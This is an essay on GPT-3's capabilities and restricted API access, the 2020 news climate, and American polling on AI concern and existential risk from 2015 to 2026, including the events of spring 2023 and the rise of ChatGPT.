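Until then, adapting a language model to a new task had usually meant training it further on thousands of examples, which changed its parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put the examples into the text that GPT-3 had to continue. If someone typed "dog, chien; house, maison; bread," the most likely next word would be "pain", because a French translation fits the pattern. The parameters stayed the same, so a user could switch to another task by typing different examples. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, about as many as the model could take in at once.

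In one test, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with random symbols or spaces between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 restored 8% of the words with only an instruction, 45% with one example added and 67% with many. People rarely write words this way, so Brown and colleagues thought the model was probably learning the task from the examples rather than recalling it from its training text, though they could not be certain.

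GPT-3 could also do some arithmetic. It added two-digit numbers correctly every time, three-digit numbers about 80% of the time and four-digit numbers about 25% of the time. The next largest version, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and longer sums less than 10% of the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 could not have memorised most of the answers. Its mistakes often came from failing to carry a 1.

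Nobody had designed GPT-3 to add. It was mostly a larger version of its predecessor, so its new abilities supported OpenAI's expectation that more computing power and data would bring further gains. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), the report of an expert workshop, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more text. Several expected still larger models to perform better. Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, soon left OpenAI to help found Anthropic.

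GPT-3 was still a long way from AGI. It could not spell words backwards, and it was poor at judging whether one sentence followed from another. Brown and colleagues discussed its wider effects under the headings of misuse, bias and energy use. They also asked people to tell its short news articles from real ones, and people were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result fitted existing concerns about AI and fake news better than concerns about losing control of a machine.

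### Who could use it

OpenAI had eventually published GPT-2, but it did not publish GPT-3. In June 2020 it launched an application programming interface (API) that let developers' programs send text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and receive a continuation. Developers had to request access and wait. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because it needed the revenue, because few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and because it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall a published model.

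OpenAI also had to approve each application before the public could use it. Its reviewers considered how open-ended the application was, because they thought programs that let anyone generate large amounts of text from any prompt were "especially susceptible to misuse". ChatGPT would later be such a program. OpenAI's concern about misinformation and spam therefore probably delayed ordinary people's access to a general-purpose model they could talk to. There were exceptions, such as the adventure game AI Dungeon, whose paying players could use GPT-3 from July 2020.

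On 18 November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported (OpenAI, 2021). By then, tens of thousands of developers around the world were using its models. Even 100,000 developers, all of them American, would have been only about one in 2,600 American adults.

Opening access to GPT-3 did not attract many users. In June 2022 the programmer Simon Willison asked people on Twitter whether they had tried it, and the most common answer was that they didn't know how to. Willison (2022) explained in *How to use the GPT-3 language model* that anyone who signed up could use it for free, without writing code, by typing into a web page and pressing a button. He thought the name "OpenAI API" had put people off. His followers presumably knew more about software than most people, so the general public was probably even less likely to have tried GPT-3.

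### The news in the summer of 2020

Brown and colleagues posted the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Reported American deaths from COVID-19 had passed 100,000 the day before, and protests over the murder of George Floyd were spreading. OpenAI launched its API on 11 June, the same day that Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to the police.

These events also shaped what reporters wrote about AI. The AI100 panel noted coverage in 2020 of AI that could trace infected people's contacts, forecast the spread of the virus and help care for the elderly. It judged that the movement against police facial recognition was most influential that summer. The panel thought coverage of GPT-3 had stimulated public interest, but it did not measure how much.

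Some of that coverage did mention extinction. In September 2020, The Guardian published an essay headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" The newspaper had instructed GPT-3 to explain why people had nothing to fear from AI, and had supplied an opening that quoted Hawking's warning about the end of the human race. Editors then assembled the essay from the best parts of eight attempts. In one passage, GPT-3 wrote that it might be unable to avoid destroying humankind, because people would program it to pursue misguided goals. This is close to Bostrom's argument, but readers encountered it as a novelty in an essay meant to reassure them.

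The pandemic took over news coverage of catastrophe. An analysis published in The Conversation covered articles in the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post that used the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic", excluding those about religion and entertainment. Almost three times as many of these articles mentioned disease in the four years from 2020 to 2023 as in the whole previous decade. COVID-19 also sharply reduced how often people shared links about climate change, a far more established worry than AI.

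The pandemic may therefore help to explain why GPT-3 did not bring back the warnings of 2014, but it cannot explain why attention receded between 2016 and 2019. GPT-3 might not have alarmed the public in a quieter year either, since few people could try it and OpenAI itself stressed misuse and bias. The pandemic may also have made the case for worrying easier to accept. Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity came out in March 2020, just as readers under lockdown were seeing that a rare disaster long predicted by specialists could happen.

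### Could people see AI?

In a Gallup survey from the autumn of 2017, about five in six Americans already used a product or service that included AI, "whether they know it or not", according to Gallup's editor-in-chief (quoted in New Straits Times, 2018). The survey defined AI broadly enough to include navigation apps, which 84% of people used.

People recognized AI more often when they could choose from a list. In December 2022 Pew Research Center asked Americans to pick out the AI in six groups of everyday products. About two-thirds knew that AI was used in fitness trackers (68%), customer service chatbots (65%) and product recommendations (64%), though fewer could identify all six, according to Pew's *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*. Some correct answers must have been guesses.

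People's failure to notice AI in the products they use does not explain the lack of concern, because it continued after concern returned. Jones (2025), in *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, reported another Gallup survey, in which nearly all Americans used products containing AI every week and 64% did not realise it. Concern about AI had risen sharply by then. Noticing the AI would also have given people little reason to fear extinction, because a system that recommends shoes is narrow and nobody expects it to take over the world.

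A better version of the explanation is that the public had seen hardly any general AI before late 2022. People could ask Siri for the weather, but not to write a poem, correct a contract and then explain its corrections. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. No national survey seems to have measured how many people used a general chatbot before then, but judging by the number of GPT-3 developers, very few probably did. Two months after the release, the Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) found that 60% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT or similar products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% had used ChatGPT by 2023 and 44% by February 2026, when 49% used some chatbot.

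People evidently did not need to see general AI to worry about its dangers. In April 2015, when Monmouth first asked, 44% of Americans were at least somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race.

People may have needed to see powerful AI to think about its danger unprompted. In November 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2022) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. When Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, the most common reasons were lost jobs (19%), privacy, surveillance or hacking (16%) and the loss of human connection (12%). Only 8% of the group mentioned AI becoming too powerful. That is about 3% of all adults, although it leaves out anyone who shared this worry among the 45% who felt equally concerned and excited.

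This is some of the best evidence that extinction had low salience at the end of these years, because respondents were not choosing from a list of answers. It also qualifies the AI100 panel's judgement, two months earlier, that the public was becoming more concerned about discrimination. Only a small share of the concerned group gave bias as a reason, fewer even than cited AI becoming too powerful.

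### Four events in eleven weeks

ChatGPT did not bring extinction back into the headlines immediately. Early reports were largely about cheating students, jobs and the chatbot's errors. Google searches for existential risk from AI rose quickly only in the spring of 2023, after four events:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model |
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful models for at least six months |
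| Early May | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google to speak about the dangers of AI |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |

The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had also signed the milder letter of January 2015. Bengio had told a magazine that year why he doubted the alarming forecasts, so signing the 2023 statement was a change of mind for him.

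The new warnings gave reporters much of what the old ones had lacked: a product readers could test themselves, a famous scientist who had resigned, and a specific request that politicians and companies could accept or refuse. The Conversation reported that in 2023, for the first time, the three American newspapers published more "apocalypse" articles touching on AI than on nuclear war. AI had been almost absent from such articles through 2015, even though Musk and Hawking had given their best-known warnings by then. Reporters may have covered those warnings without using the word "apocalypse", but the count suggests the peak of 2014 and 2015 was low compared with 2023.

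### The chatbot or the warnings?

One explanation for the return is that using ChatGPT, or watching others use it, persuaded people that powerful AI was possible. Another is that people became worried because experts told them to be. The two make different predictions about when worry should have risen, and the Monmouth poll of late January 2023 falls at a useful moment, two months after ChatGPT appeared and about two months before the pause letter. Its results can be set beside the same questions from 2015:

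| | April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| AI would do more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
| AI would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about this | 16% | 25% |

Worry about extinction was therefore higher before the warnings of 2023 than a few months after those of Musk and Hawking. Opinion about jobs and about AI in general had hardly changed, so people had not simply become more pessimistic about AI overall.

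This is weak evidence that the chatbot raised concern more than the warnings did. Monmouth did not ask the question between 2015 and 2023, so the rise could have happened before ChatGPT. The 2023 poll had only 805 respondents and a margin of error of 5.7 points, though an 11-point rise is probably too large to be chance. In 2023 people also heard several new questions before the one about extinction, including whether AI needed a federal regulator like the one for drugs, which may have made the danger sound more official.

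The Monmouth University Polling Institute found similar levels of worry among people who had followed the news about AI and people who had not. If ChatGPT had caused the rise, the first group should have been more worried. Adults under 35 had heard the most about AI and were the least worried, at 46%, compared with 61% of those aged 55 and over.

A YouGov poll from 7 to 11 April 2023 points the other way. Among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often, 63% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age could account for some of this gap, because young people use these tools more and were also more concerned in this poll (60% of adults under 30, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over). People who were already anxious about AI may also have been more curious to try it. Monmouth's poll ten weeks earlier found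 the reverse age pattern, possibly because it reached a random sample by telephone while YouGov used an online panel of volunteers. Until someone explains the difference, neither result is strong evidence.

YouGov's overall figure shows no sign that the pause letter frightened many more people. Two weeks after the letter, 46% were at least somewhat concerned, the same share as in a larger YouGov poll earlier that month. In the larger poll, YouGov had just told people about the letter and its "profound risks to society and humanity", while in the later one it asked about extinction first. Monmouth had found 55% worried in January, but the questions differed too much for this to show a fall. Among YouGov's nine possible causes of human extinction, AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

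Yet Hoes and Gilardi's experiments showed that warnings can change minds. The timing of the Google searches also suggests that the warnings mattered, since ChatGPT had been available for more than three months before interest in extinction surged. ChatGPT may have made people worry before the warnings drew their attention to existential risk. A person who found ChatGPT unsettling in January might have had no reason to search for "existential risk" until Hinton resigned in May.

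The effects of ChatGPT and of the expert warnings are hard to separate on the evidence of this one episode, because ChatGPT helped to produce the warnings. The pause letter used GPT-4 as the benchmark for the models it covered, and Hinton said that the progress of such models had changed his view of how soon machines might surpass people. Editors were also more likely to put his resignation on the front page when millions of their readers were using a chatbot. ChatGPT would therefore be part of the reason for concern even among people who learned about the danger from Hinton.

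Separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT would require people exposed to only one of them. The years around 2015 come closest, when there were warnings but no ChatGPT, but those warnings came mostly from outsiders to the field, and 30% of Americans told Monmouth that they had never heard of artificial intelligence. An order from Italy's data regulator cut off access to ChatGPT there for about four weeks in April 2023, but Italians had already been able to use it for four months.

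### Concern since 2021

Pew has asked Americans about AI in daily life in almost every year since 2021. The first two columns of figures come from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the last from Gottfried and colleagues, who used separate surveys in some years:

| Survey on concern | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Had used ChatGPT that year |
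|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not yet released |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | No figure |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The December survey began less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the next one came two months after the statement on extinction, so either event could explain the rise. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists more capable systems, more public attention and more personal experience as possible reasons for the change, without choosing between them. It also reports finding no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI that could settle such questions.

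Concern rose by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little, according to a Pew Research Center breakdown quoted by OODA Loop. The share who had heard a lot also grew, from 26% to 33%, according to Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 132* (2023). But in December 2022 those people had been less concerned than people who had heard a little, so the growth of that group would by itself have lowered overall concern slightly.

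After 2023 the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT more than doubled, while the share concerned about AI stayed at about 50%. If each new user had become more worried, concern should have kept growing. Perhaps only people's first exposure to general AI raised their concern, and they could get that by reading about ChatGPT or watching a colleague use it. The exception is adults under 30, whose concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

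Question wording affects the size of these figures. Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in Pew's latest survey. But in all five, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one.

Pew's question is also about AI in daily life, so the 52% figure does not measure how many Americans fear extinction. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Job losses were already the most common reason for concern in 2021. Pew has not published a similar breakdown of people's own reasons for 2026, so it is unclear whether more than a few would now mention AI becoming too powerful.
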